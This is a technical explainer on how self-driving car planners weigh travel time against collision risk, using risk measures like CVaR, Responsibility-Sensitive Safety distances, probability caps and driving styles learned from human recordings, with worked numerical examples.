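Suppose a car can pass a 100-metre row of parked cars at 30 km/h, which takes 12 seconds, or at 50 km/h, which takes 7.2. Once in 10 million passes, someone steps out 10 metres ahead. With a one-second reaction time and hard braking, the slower car hits the person at 24 km/h. The faster car hits the person at 50 km/h, before it begins to brake. On Monfort and Mueller's injury curve, the risk of serious or fatal injury is about 10% at 24 km/h and 50% at 50 km/h. If the designer treats such an injury as equal to 100 million seconds of travel time (a little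 over three years), the expected penalty for the collision is 10 million seconds for the slower car and 50 million for the faster one.

| Measure | Cost at 30 km/h (seconds) | Cost at 50 km/h (seconds) | Preferred speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 13.0 | 12.2 | 50 km/h |
| Worst case | 10,000,012 | 50,000,007 | 30 km/h |
| VaR at 1% | 12.0 | 7.2 | 50 km/h |
| CVaR at 1% | 112 | 507 | 30 km/h |

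CVaR here is the average cost of the worst 1% of passes. Out of 10 million passes, that is 100,000 passes, one of which ends in a collision. At 30 km/h, their average cost is 12 + 10,000,000/100,000 = 112 seconds.

Expected value favours 50 km/h only narrowly. If someone stepped out once in 8 million passes, it would favour 30.

VaR at 1% favours 50 km/h however bad the collision is, because the collision happens in fewer than one pass in 100. Majumdar and Pavone give an example in which VaR at 30% ranks an option with a 20% chance of a loss of 10 billion above one whose loss never exceeds 3. A cap on collision probability similarly leaves out severity. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

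Judged by the worst case, 30 km/h is the better choice here, but staying parked would be better still. CVaR equals the expected value when the fraction is 100% and approaches the worst case as the fraction shrinks. In this example, 30 km/h has the better CVaR for any fraction below 83%.

CVaR also belongs to a class that the survey *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) calls coherent risk measures, which satisfy four axioms. One of these is monotonicity: if one option's cost is at least as high as another's in every outcome, it must not be rated less risky. The common practice of adding the variance to the average cost breaks this rule. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers in four equally likely situations. The first has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The second controller's cost is never lower than the first's, but this method rates it less risky, at 3.44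 against 3.75, because its costs vary less.

A coherent risk measure can still give inconsistent results when a planner applies it repeatedly. Majumdar and Pavone describe a plan that fails a CVaR test at the start but would pass it a moment later, no matter what happened in between. They suggest applying the measure one step at a time, starting at the end of the plan and carrying each result back to the step before. This removes the inconsistency but makes the final number harder to interpret.

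### Whose risk counts

In the example, a collision would injure the pedestrian but have little effect on the car's occupants, so a planner that counted only the occupants' risk would barely slow down.

Geisslinger and colleagues designed their planner to share risk more fairly. It first sorts trajectories by validity, partly by whether they stay below a maximum acceptable risk. Among valid trajectories it adds the costs of risk, travel time and comfort. If none is valid, only risk counts. Four principles make up the risk cost:

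- The Bayes principle (minimise total risk) adds the average risk over all road users.
- The equality principle adds the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- The maximin principle (protect the worst-off) adds the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
- The responsibility principle discounts the risk of people who create danger, for example by breaking traffic rules, but never to zero.

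These principles can conflict. Suppose one trajectory gives two road users risks of 4 and 4 in a million, and another gives them 4 and 1. With equal weights, the Bayes and equality terms total 4 + 0 = 4 for the first trajectory and 2.5 + 3 = 5.5 for the second. If the other terms are equal, the planner picks the first, even though it raises one person's risk and lowers nobody's. In a 2023 critique, the legal scholar Lando Kirchmair and the philosopher Norbert Paulo also argued that some of the principles can conflict.

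Averaging risk over road users can also make the car less careful around each person on a busy street. With 20 road users nearby, a given danger to one pedestrian adds a tenth as much to the Bayes term as it would with two, while the penalty for delay stays the same.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner, with equal weights, in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a selfish planner that minimised only its own car's risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. Under the ethical planner, the car faced about the same risk as under the selfish one, while other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much less. The crash results were less clear, since harm to third parties was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. They attributed this to the small number of crashes and to errors in the risk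 model. They could not test the responsibility principle because the other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that this planner calculates everyone's risk from the information available to the car. A driver with the automated car in a blind spot has much less information about what it will do. For each encounter, their own planner estimates the risk to the car based on the car's information and the risk to the other road user based on what that person would know. An egoistic version minimises the average of the car's risks, an altruistic version minimises the average of the others' risks, and a collective version minimises the mean of those two averages. All three also try to keep to a reference path and speed.

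The researchers used 683 scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 at merges and 65 from recorded traffic on an American highway. They ran each scenario once with the egoistic planner and three times each with the collective and altruistic planners, at low, moderate and high uncertainty about the car's plans. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. Its average distance travelled stayed within 2% of the egoistic planner's in every group of scenarios. The altruistic planner did worst overall. At T-junctions it covered up to 11% less distance and on average came closer to other vehicles.

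These percentages measure the planner's own risk estimate, which it was also minimising, not injuries or crashes. The estimate uses the energy formula above, which gives nearly the same severity from both points of view, so the study tests differences in uncertainty more than the difference in harm between a driver and a cyclist. Tolksdorf and colleagues also set the uncertainty levels by hand, and again the other road users did not react. The study still gives some evidence that a car can take account of other people's risk without driving much more slowly.

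### When the predicted probabilities are wrong

All these calculations depend on calibration, which means that if a system predicts a 10% risk, a collision should follow about 10% of the time. Small errors matter most for rare events. In the cyclist example, halving the standard deviation cut the collision probability about 700-fold. Rare probabilities are also hard to check. To show with 95% confidence that someone steps out less than once in 10 million passes, a developer needs about 30 million passes in which nobody does.

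More common risks are easier to test. Li, Que and colleagues took 5,962 simulated traffic scenes and projected 15 constant-speed paths through each. With detections from both the car and a roadside sensor, the system overestimated moderate and high risks. Paths with a predicted risk of 35% collided 24% of the time, and those with a predicted risk of 75% collided 57% of the time. With only the car's own detections, it underestimated the lowest risks, and 7.1% of the paths with a predicted risk of zero hit someone. These figures are not crash rates for the real planner, which decides again every 0.2 seconds, whereas the test paths last four seconds and never brake.

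One response is to assume more uncertainty than the software reports, but this can backfire. Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, drove a small simulated robot down a corridor full of pedestrians. They deliberately made it overconfident or underconfident about the pedestrians' movements and about its own position. In the most crowded setting they found:

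| Confidence about pedestrians | Confidence about own position | Average predicted risk | Time steps in collision | Runs completed | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| too high | too high | 0.09% | 4.8% | 88% | 0.80 m/s |
| too high | too low | 0.04% | 5.3% | 47% | 0.80 m/s |
| too low | too high | 1.59% | 4.1% | 95% | 0.72 m/s |
| too low | too low | 0.76% | 4.8% | 67% | 0.80 m/s |

The robot moved more slowly and succeeded more often when its planner accounted only for uncertainty about the pedestrians. When the planner also accounted for uncertainty about the robot's own position, the robot sped up and failed more often. Serfling and colleagues call this effect probability dilution. Suppose the robot is heading straight for a person and will hit anyone within a metre of its path. If the predicted position has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the calculated risk is 95%. If the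 standard deviation is 5 metres, the risk falls to 16%, because most of the probability now lies more than a metre from the path. Even at the robot's most cautious setting, the predicted rate of contact was less than half the actual rate. These results come from a small robot in a corridor, not a car, but dilution follows from the arithmetic and could affect any planner that calculates risk this way.

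Serfling and colleagues scored the predictions by two standard formulas, where *P* is the predicted risk and *C* is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise:

Brier score = average of (*P* − *C*)²

log loss = −average of [*C* log *P* + (1 − *C*) log(1 − *P*)]

Log loss is more useful than the Brier score for rare events because it heavily penalises a collision to which the system had assigned a near-zero probability. The Brier score differs by a factor of 1.4 between the first and third rows of the table, while the log loss differs by a factor of eight.

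Some planners override predictions that look wrong. Tolksdorf and colleagues found that WaleNet, a prediction network that Geisslinger and colleagues had also used, was often overconfident and predicted physically impossible movements. When a prediction exceeded an acceleration limit, they replaced it with the assumption that the road user would keep the same speed and rate of turn. Serfling and colleagues plan to try conformal prediction, which widens or narrows the predicted range according to how often recent outcomes fell outside it.

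CVaR also offers some protection against underestimated probabilities. Majumdar and Pavone explain that any coherent risk measure equals the expected cost under the worst of a set of probability distributions. For CVaR at 1%, that set includes every distribution in which no outcome is more than 100 times as likely as predicted. In the parked-car example, CVaR at 1% therefore equals the expected cost if someone stepped out once in 100,000 passes.

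But CVaR cannot help with a person the software has not detected, because the estimated risk is zero and stays zero when multiplied by a hundred. Better information can help. When Li, Que and colleagues added the roadside sensor's detections, the share of paths rated zero-risk that hit someone fell from 7.1% to 2.9%. Their planner also assumes that every pedestrian it detects walking will continue at the same velocity, even if the prediction network predicts that the person will stop.

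## Hard limits on risk: safe distances, probability caps and the car that will not move

A constraint, or hard limit, caps the risk that a planner may accept to save time. The planner first discards every trajectory that breaks the limit, then compares the rest on speed and comfort:

minimise cost(trajectory), subject to risk(trajectory) ≤ limit

Suppose the car behind the delivery van estimates the collision risk at 1 in 1,000 for pulling out at once, 1 in 200,000 for edging round and 1 in a million for waiting. With a limit of 1 in 100,000, the planner discards the first option and picks the second because it is faster than the third. Waiting is five times as safe as edging round, but this doesn't affect the choice because both are within the limit.

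### The safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the best-known hard limit for driving, does not use probabilities. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They doubted that test driving could ever prove a car safe enough. Human drivers have a fatal crash about once in a million hours. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take around 30 billion miles of driving, and the developer would have to repeat the test after every change to the planning software.

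Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns five common-sense rules into formulas: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where you can't see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes it as a way to break safety down into checkable conditions more than a method of driving. A developer can therefore put RSS on top of any planner, including a neural network.

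The first rule gives a minimum following distance. Suppose the front car, at speed *v*_f, brakes as hard as *b*_f. It stops after *v*_f²/2*b*_f. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at *a* during its response time ρ, covering *v*_rρ + ½*a*ρ² and reaching a speed of *v*_r + *a*ρ. It then brakes at *b*_r or harder. The gap has to cover the difference between the two stopping distances:

gap = *v*_rρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*_r + *a*ρ)²/2*b*_r − *v*_f²/2*b*_f

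If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. The table shows the minimum for two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 3 m/s² and a front car that brakes at 8 m/s².

| | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car, response time | 10.4 m | 10.4 m |
| Rear car, braking from 21.5 m/s | 57.8 m | 38.5 m |
| Front car, braking from 20 m/s | −25.0 m | −25.0 m |
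| Minimum gap | 43 m | 24 m |

While the gap is long enough, the planner may choose any action. Once the gap becomes too short, the car must brake at *b*_r or harder after its response time has passed, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, because each dangerous period begins at a gap where braking can still prevent a collision and ends with a safe gap or a standstill. With several cars nearby, the planner calculates the highest acceleration that each one allows and applies the lowest of these limits. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified the distance rules for cars travelling in the same direction and towards each other.

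Automatic emergency braking usually works from time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) points out that a car at 10 m/s can follow another at 9.99 m/s with a gap of three centimetres and still be three seconds from a collision. A system that intervenes at two seconds would not yet brake. RSS would already have required braking, because it allows for the front car stopping suddenly.

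The proof covers only crashes that the car itself would cause. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway can't stop other cars from driving into it, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a car forbidden from ever being in that position could never leave the parking lot. Qi (2024) concludes in *Dilemma of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Longitudinal Mixed Autonomous Vehicles Flow* that RSS alone cannot guarantee safety among human drivers.

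### The trade-off inside the assumptions

RSS has no weight for travel time, but its parameters have much the same effect. At 20 m/s, a lane of 5-metre cars all keeping the minimum gap carries about 1,500 cars an hour if that gap is 43 metres and 2,500 if it is 24 metres. The shorter gap is safe only if the rear car can brake at 6 m/s². If a wet road limits it to 4 m/s², then in the worst case it hits the stationary front car at about 45 km/h.

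The safe distance also depends on how hard the front car can brake. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) observes that a planner prepared for the best brakes on the road would have to follow every car as if it were a race car. If the planner assumes no upper limit on the front car's braking, the 43-metre gap grows to 68 metres, the distance it would need to stop before hitting a wall.

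In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) calculated the gap for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h) under a wide range of conditions. The table gives some of their results, with gaps in metres and braking in units of *g* (9.8 m/s²).

| Front car's braking | Rear car 0.05–0.1 *g* (ice) | Rear car 0.3–0.4 *g* | Rear car 0.6–1.0 *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.3 *g* | 621 | 26 | 2 |
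| 0.5–0.6 *g* | 674 | 79 | 19 |
| 0.7–1.0 *g* | 695 | 100 | 41 |
| over 1 *g* | 727 | 132 | 72 |

A planner can't determine for certain which cell applies. It lacks data on the condition of the front car's brakes and tyres, and its estimate of its own car's braking may be wrong, since hot or wet brakes, worn tyres and bends all reduce braking. A single setting for the worst case would require gaps of over 700 metres even on a dry summer road.

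Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the original formula, which compares only where the two cars come to rest. Althoff and Lösch show in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow* why this can fail when the rear car has better brakes. In their example, a car at 30 m/s is 20 metres behind one at 20 m/s. The front car brakes at 3 m/s², and a second later the rear car brakes at 10 m/s². Judged by stopping points alone, the rear car stops 12 metres behind the front car, but it would have hit the front car less than two seconds after that car began braking. The original proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the rear car has the weaker brakes, so Koopman and colleagues added a term to the formula that does.

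Some published parameters are chosen more to keep traffic moving than to reflect what cars can physically do. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, written for its open-source RSS software, assumes that cars accelerate sideways at no more than 0.2 m/s², although it acknowledges that they can do much more. Two cars 2 metres wide in the middle of 3-metre lanes each have half a metre to the lane line. A car that drifted at 0.2 m/s² for a two-second response time and then corrected at 0.8 m/s² would use exactly that half metre. If the assumed drift were any higher, the RSS rule would not allow either car to pass the other. This is a sensible way to get a usable rule, but it means that the "worst case" is partly a decision about how much caution is practical in traffic.

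### What the gaps cost in traffic

With Intel's suggested values, a car at 50 km/h must stay about 41 metres behind another at the same speed, compared with the 25 metres that German drivers usually leave. Intel warns that a big difference between the braking assumed for the front and rear cars makes it impossible to drive in dense traffic.

Althoff and Lösch are more optimistic. They used recordings of about 8,500 vehicles on a Los Angeles boulevard and a highway to calculate how many gaps would be unsafe at different reaction times. With a human reaction time of 2 seconds, 52% of the gaps on the boulevard and 61% on the highway were too short. With an automated car's reaction time of 0.3 seconds, only 3% and 1% were. An automated car could therefore follow about as closely as people do and almost always keep a safe gap.

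This result depends largely on the assumption that all cars brake equally hard, at 8 m/s². When two cars travel at the same speed, the required gap is then the distance the rear car covers during its response time, which is 6 metres at 20 m/s. The assumption is reasonable for cars in good condition on the same dry road, but it leaves no margin for worn tyres.

Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, found the published version of RSS too conservative in 6,146 recorded car-following cases from Shanghai. They replaced the assumption of maximum acceleration with the car's actual acceleration a moment earlier. In the worked example, this would cut the gap for a car at steady speed from 43 metres to 35. The modified cars drove faster and closer together. In most of the 223 near-crashes in the data, the mean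 minimum time to collision also rose, from about 1.6 seconds to between 3.4 and 4.1, depending on the controller. Intel had considered and rejected a similar change, partly because a car may speed up without being commanded to, for example on a downhill slope.

Long gaps also encourage other drivers to cut in. *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (2026) uses a traffic model to estimate that drivers who exploit automated cars in this way reduce a road's capacity by about 1% if each disturbance lasts 5 seconds and 9% if it lasts 25. Shorter gaps would not stop all cut-ins. In the recordings Althoff and Lösch used, about a quarter of the gaps that drivers moved into were already unsafe by human standards.

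### IEEE 2846 and "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the parameters. The industry has so far agreed on which assumptions to consider, but not on their values. IEEE 2846, which the engineering association IEEE published in April 2022, lists a minimum set of assumptions about other road users' "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour in various scenarios. It applies to safety models in general, not only to RSS. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the example of whether a human driver would expect a pedestrian near the road to jump sideways into traffic at any moment.

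Developers still have to choose the numbers. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024) offers methods for choosing and validating them. In principle, one company could assume that the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² and another that it brakes at 12 m/s². If their own cars had weak brakes, the first company's car would need a gap of 43 metres at 20 m/s and the second's would need 51. The IEEE working group says on its page, *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, that the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system.

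### Caps on collision probability

A chance constraint allows some risk but caps it:

P(collision) ≤ δ

For a car passing a cyclist, the cap sets a minimum clearance. With the 0.5-metre standard deviation from the earlier example, a cap of 1% requires 1.16 metres, 1 in 10,000 requires 1.86 metres and 1 in a million requires 2.38 metres. Doubling the standard deviation doubles all three distances.

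A designer must also decide whether the cap applies to each check or to the whole trajectory. An eight-second trajectory checked ten times a second has 80 checks, so a 1% cap on each could in the worst case allow a total risk of 80%. Dividing the 1% among the checks keeps the total within 1% but raises the required clearance from 1.16 to 1.83 metres. This is usually too cautious, because neighbouring checks mostly count the same possible collision.

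Small caps can still permit many crashes. If a car took the full risk allowed by a cap of 1 in 10,000 once a minute, it would crash about once a week when driving non-stop. Like value at risk, the cap ignores how severe a crash would be. It also relies on predicted probabilities, which were too low when Serfling and colleagues' robot used a chance constraint in a crowded corridor.

### Keeping a way to stop

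Another approach is to require an escape route at all times. In each cycle, the planner plans the next short stretch of driving and an emergency manoeuvre, usually braking to a stop, that begins where the stretch ends. It then checks that the manoeuvre avoids everywhere other road users could be by then. If the check succeeds, the car may drive the stretch. If the planner can't find a safe combination in the next cycle, the car carries out the emergency manoeuvre it has already checked.

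The area a car must avoid grows quickly as it plans further ahead. A pedestrian who can run at 3 metres per second could be anywhere within 3 metres after one second and within 9 metres after three. Planners therefore ignore some of the things other people could do. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes how Althoff and colleagues exclude any behaviour that would make the other person solely responsible for a crash. This guarantees that the car will not cause a collision in the next one or two seconds.

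The same requirement limits speed where the view is blocked. Suppose someone could step out from behind a parked car 10 metres ahead. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 m/s², the car can stop in time only at 32 km/h or less. If the person could step out directly in front of the bumper, the car could not stop in time at any speed. Koopman and colleagues remark that treating every parked car as if it hid a child waiting to run out at the worst moment would cause permanent gridlock.

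A car can also avoid a collision by swerving. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, but the distance covered during a swerve grows only in proportion to speed, so at high speed a swerve needs less room. *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (2020) proves that cars which can either brake or swerve may follow one another more closely at high speed than RSS allows. The proof requires every vehicle in the group to keep its prescribed distance, which human drivers often fail to do.

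### When the car finds no acceptable move

In dense traffic, a strict planner may reject every option except staying put, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. To join a lane at 20 m/s with a safe distance of 43 metres in front and 43 behind, a car needs a gap of about 91 metres, including its own length. A lane carrying 1,800 cars an hour at that speed has a car every 40 metres on average. Even with the 24-metre distances, the joining car needs a gap of 53 metres.

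The difficulty comes from treating other drivers as if they won't react, so better sensors don't solve it. People merge into gaps that are too short at first and rely on the driver behind to slow down. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly reject a rule that a lane change must never affect anyone else. They accept that the rule is careful but argue that a car following it would block traffic.

A planner can instead predict how others will respond, and start a merge if the driver behind will probably make room. This gets the car moving, but its safety then depends on the prediction being right, and the driver behind may be looking at a phone. The planner can keep some protection by moving towards the lane gradually and staying able to abort, but this makes the merge slower and may confuse other drivers.

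In *SMART-Merge Planner*, Mohammadnejad, D'sa and colleagues (2025) used weights to handle forced merges. Their planner, developed at Honda's research institute, adds up penalties for collision, delay, discomfort and staying in the merge lane. It completed all of several hundred simulated merges, faster than the planners they compared it with. They left uncertain motion, sensor noise and prediction errors for future work, so the result is only weak evidence of how the planner would handle a driver who seems to yield and then doesn't.

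Other remedies keep the limit but adjust it to conditions. Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the conditions a car may meet into many narrow sets, such as dry, flat highway at 54 to 56 mph, and proving a safe distance for each. *VLM-CASE* (2026) uses a vision-language model, a neural network that interprets images and text, to adapt safe distances to the surroundings. With either method, the car can avoid leaving the gap needed on ice when the weather is good. But the guarantee holds only if the software recognises the conditions correctly, so it would not cover an undetected patch of ice.

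### When every option breaks the limit

Althoff and Lösch estimate that 11% to 14% of lane changes in their recordings would leave an automated car too close to another vehicle, even with a 0.3-second response time. If a car travelling at 20 m/s has a required gap of 24 metres and another car cuts in 10 metres ahead, then braking, holding speed and accelerating all break the limit for the next second or so. A planner that only checks whether a trajectory passes cannot rank braking above the other two. Mohammadnejad and colleagues mention that planners based on mathematical optimisation sometimes find no workable plan in complex traffic.

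RSS avoids this particular deadlock by requiring the car to brake until the gap is safe. But the proof no longer applies, because the gap was already unsafe when the danger began. A gap below the limit can still be long enough to avoid a crash. If both cars can brake at 8 m/s² and the rear one reacts in half a second without speeding up first, 10 metres is just enough. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous test scenarios, therefore uses a second version of the RSS distances, based on physical limits, to distinguish situations where a car could still avoid a crash from those where it couldn't.

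The usual remedy in optimisation is to soften the limit. The planner may exceed it, but pays for each metre by which the gap is too short:

minimise travel time + λ × shortfall

The emergency options now score differently, so the planner can choose the one that comes closest to meeting the limit. But λ also sets how much time the planner must save to justify each metre of shortfall. At 0.1 seconds per metre, saving two seconds would justify a gap 20 metres too short. At 100 seconds per metre, a 14-metre shortfall would have to save over 23 minutes, so in practice the planner would break the limit only when no option met it.

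A high λ still doesn't ensure that the planner picks the least harmful option in an emergency. The penalty for a gap 5 metres too short is the same behind a cyclist as behind a lorry, and at 30 km/h as at 110. When no trajectory is valid, Geisslinger and colleagues' planner avoids this problem by considering only the risk of injury. A rulebook can achieve something similar by ranking the limits, so that the car breaks the least important one first.

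## Learning the trade-off from human drivers

The weights, caps and safe distances described so far contain numbers that engineers have to choose. Engineers can instead learn the trade-off from people, who weigh speed against safety whenever they drive.

### Copying recorded driving

Imitation learning starts from a log of human driving, cut into pairs. Each pair holds an observation *o*, such as the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and the action *a* that the driver took next. Training adjusts the policy π to give the recorded actions as high a probability as possible:

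minimise −Σ log π(*a* | *o*), summed over all recorded pairs

The resulting policy can drive on its own. The formula has no term for travel time or collision risk, so the policy copies the drivers' speeds and gaps without anyone deciding how much travel time to give up to avoid a crash.

Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022), in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, measured how well drivers kept to two rules in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection of recorded American traffic. They scored speed as the limit divided by the driver's speed, capped at 1. They left out vehicles below 80% of the limit, which were mostly parked or in queues. More than 60% of the rest kept to the limit, and the average score was 0.967, equivalent to driving about 3% too fast. Scores below 0.75, which correspond to driving more than a third over the limit, were rare.

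Short gaps were more common. Just over half of drivers always stayed at least three seconds behind the vehicle in front, and about a fifth scored below 0.75, the score for a steady gap of 2.25 seconds. Three seconds is a cautious standard, though. German drivers usually leave 25 metres at 50 km/h, which is a gap of 1.8 seconds.

In *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024) checked four other datasets and found that between 0.04% and 1.8% of road users crossed a solid line. Neither study counted rolling stops at stop signs, which a policy could copy in the same way.

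A policy can also pick up faults from a scripted demonstrator. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, trained a network to copy a scripted driver in the CARLA simulator, then checked its commands against parts of the British Highway Code. The network kept a safe following distance in 75% to 87% of cases, depending on conditions, and never slowed when it had to give way to a pedestrian. On roads labelled icy, it kept to a safe speed only 43.6% of the time, which the researchers attribute to demonstrations that broke the rule. The ice result is doubtful because the demonstrations were recorded in clear and rainy weather, and the image model that labelled the road surface may have mistaken wet road for ice. Further training with a reward for obeying the rules raised the icy-road figure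 to 100% but improved following distance by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

### Inferring the weights behind the driving

Inverse reinforcement learning also starts from recorded driving, but it produces a reward instead of a policy. A planner then chooses trajectories that score well on that reward. The most common version assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the better option. As *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) explains, it treats lower-cost behaviour as exponentially more probable:

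P(trajectory *i*) = e^(score of *i*) / Σ e^(score of *j*), summed over all candidates *j*

For each recorded moment, the software generates candidate trajectories and scores them with the current weights. Training then adjusts the weights so that the candidate closest to the driver's actual trajectory becomes more probable.

Suppose that passing a row of parked cars at 50 km/h instead of 30 saves 4.8 seconds, and 90% of drivers choose 50. On a second street the faster speed saves the same time but adds twice as much crash risk, and 75% choose it. If *a* is the weight on a second, *b* the weight on a crash and *r* the added risk on the first street, the formula gives:

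4.8*a* − *br* = ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20

4.8*a* − 2*br* = ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10

Solving these gives *br* = 1.10 and *a* = 0.69, so the drivers treat the added risk on the first street as equal to 1.6 seconds. If that risk is one in a million, they treat a crash as equal to 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days.

Data from the first street alone would fit many pairs of *a* and *b*. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of the method, since several reward functions can lead to the same best behaviour. The calculation also assumes that drivers know the risk, so it can't distinguish drivers who accept a risk from those who haven't noticed it. If the true risk is ten times what drivers believe, a designer who enters the true figure will conclude that a crash is worth only 160,000 seconds to them.

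The weights are also unreliable in situations missing from the recordings. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) fitted weights for small vehicles travelling in pairs. Because the drivers were nearly always cruising, the researchers had to add extra low-speed samples to give standing still a sensible penalty. They still changed several weights before using the planner, since a fit to single moments misses problems that build up over a whole drive.

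Motional's engineers have tested the method in cars. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced their planner DriveIRL, which drove on the Las Vegas Strip. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) later compared four planners on public roads in Las Vegas. DriveIRL generates candidate trajectories by a simple recipe and picks one with a neural network trained on 1,360 hours of expert human driving. DriveIRL-Safe first removes candidates that seem likely to end in a collision. TreeIRL gets its candidates from a search over sequences of acceleration and braking, guided by a hand-written reward with a large collision penalty. The fourth planner uses that search without the learned network.

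| Planner | Miles driven | Miles per safety takeover | Miles per slow-driving complaint | Seconds above the limit per 30-second simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL | 64 | 1.4 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| DriveIRL-Safe | 88 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Search only | 116 | 7.7 | none in 116 | 3.8 |
| TreeIRL | 268 | 17.9 | 134 | 5.0 |

The learned network did poorly without a separate safety filter. Adding the filter made takeovers much rarer but doubled the rate of complaints about slow driving. TreeIRL had lower rates of both than DriveIRL. These results come from short distances, with only about 15 takeovers for TreeIRL, and safety drivers sometimes took over when the car would not have crashed.

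Adding the network to the search increased the time above the limit in these simulations but reduced speeding in a separate test on about 7,000 nuPlan scenarios, so the results don't clearly show that the network learned to speed. The evidence on following distance is stronger. *HAD-Gen* (2025) inferred a separate reward for each driving style and trained simulated drivers on it. Their time gaps closely matched the human data, except that gaps near zero were more common than in real traffic.

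### Choosing between pairs of drives

Preference learning starts from pairs of drives and a label for each pair that records which one a person preferred. It fits a reward *R* that predicts these choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula, as in *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*R*(B) − *R*(A)))

If drive A scores 2 points higher than drive B, the formula predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time. Training adjusts *R* to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The designer can then use *R* to train a policy or rank trajectories.

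The learned reward depends on what the designer assumes people are judging. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) compares the assumption that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward to the assumption that they prefer the clip with the better decisions. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding along an empty road and another shows a car waiting behind a van. The first may earn more reward for progress even though the second driver made better choices. If people judge the decisions but the designer assumes they judge total progress, the fitted reward will be wrong.

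Many of the preferences used in recent driving research come from rules, language models or simulated passengers rather than directly from people. In *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a rule-based score sorts trajectories into desirable and undesirable, so the policy learns the trade-off built into that score. *DriveJudge* (2026) uses 862 pairs that GPT-4 labelled and people checked. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) infers a passenger's weights from emotional responses to whole trips, but tests the method on simulated passengers.

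Even real human choices reveal little about rare crashes. If one way of driving has a one-in-a-million crash risk and another has twice that, nearly every clip of either ends safely. People watching the clips can judge the gaps and the braking, but they can't see the difference in risk.

### Missing crashes and recoveries

Human drivers have about one fatal crash per million hours, so the 1,500 hours in nuPlan had about a 0.15% chance of containing one. Near misses are also scarce. In Kurenkov and colleagues' four datasets, at most 0.42% of road users came within two seconds of a collision. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) notes that most of a driving log shows cars keeping to their lane at a nearly constant speed. Recoveries are rare because competent drivers seldom get close to the road edge.

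A learned policy makes small errors that the recorded drivers did not. If it steers slightly too far to the right, the car reaches a position that is rare in the log. The policy's next action is then less reliable and may take the car farther right. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes this as a mismatch between the situations the recorded drivers encountered and those the policy encounters.

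Suppose a policy takes ten actions a second, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of taking the car into an unfamiliar situation. If it always recovers within a second, it spends about 1% of its time in such situations. If it never recovers, it has a 45% chance of being in one after a minute.

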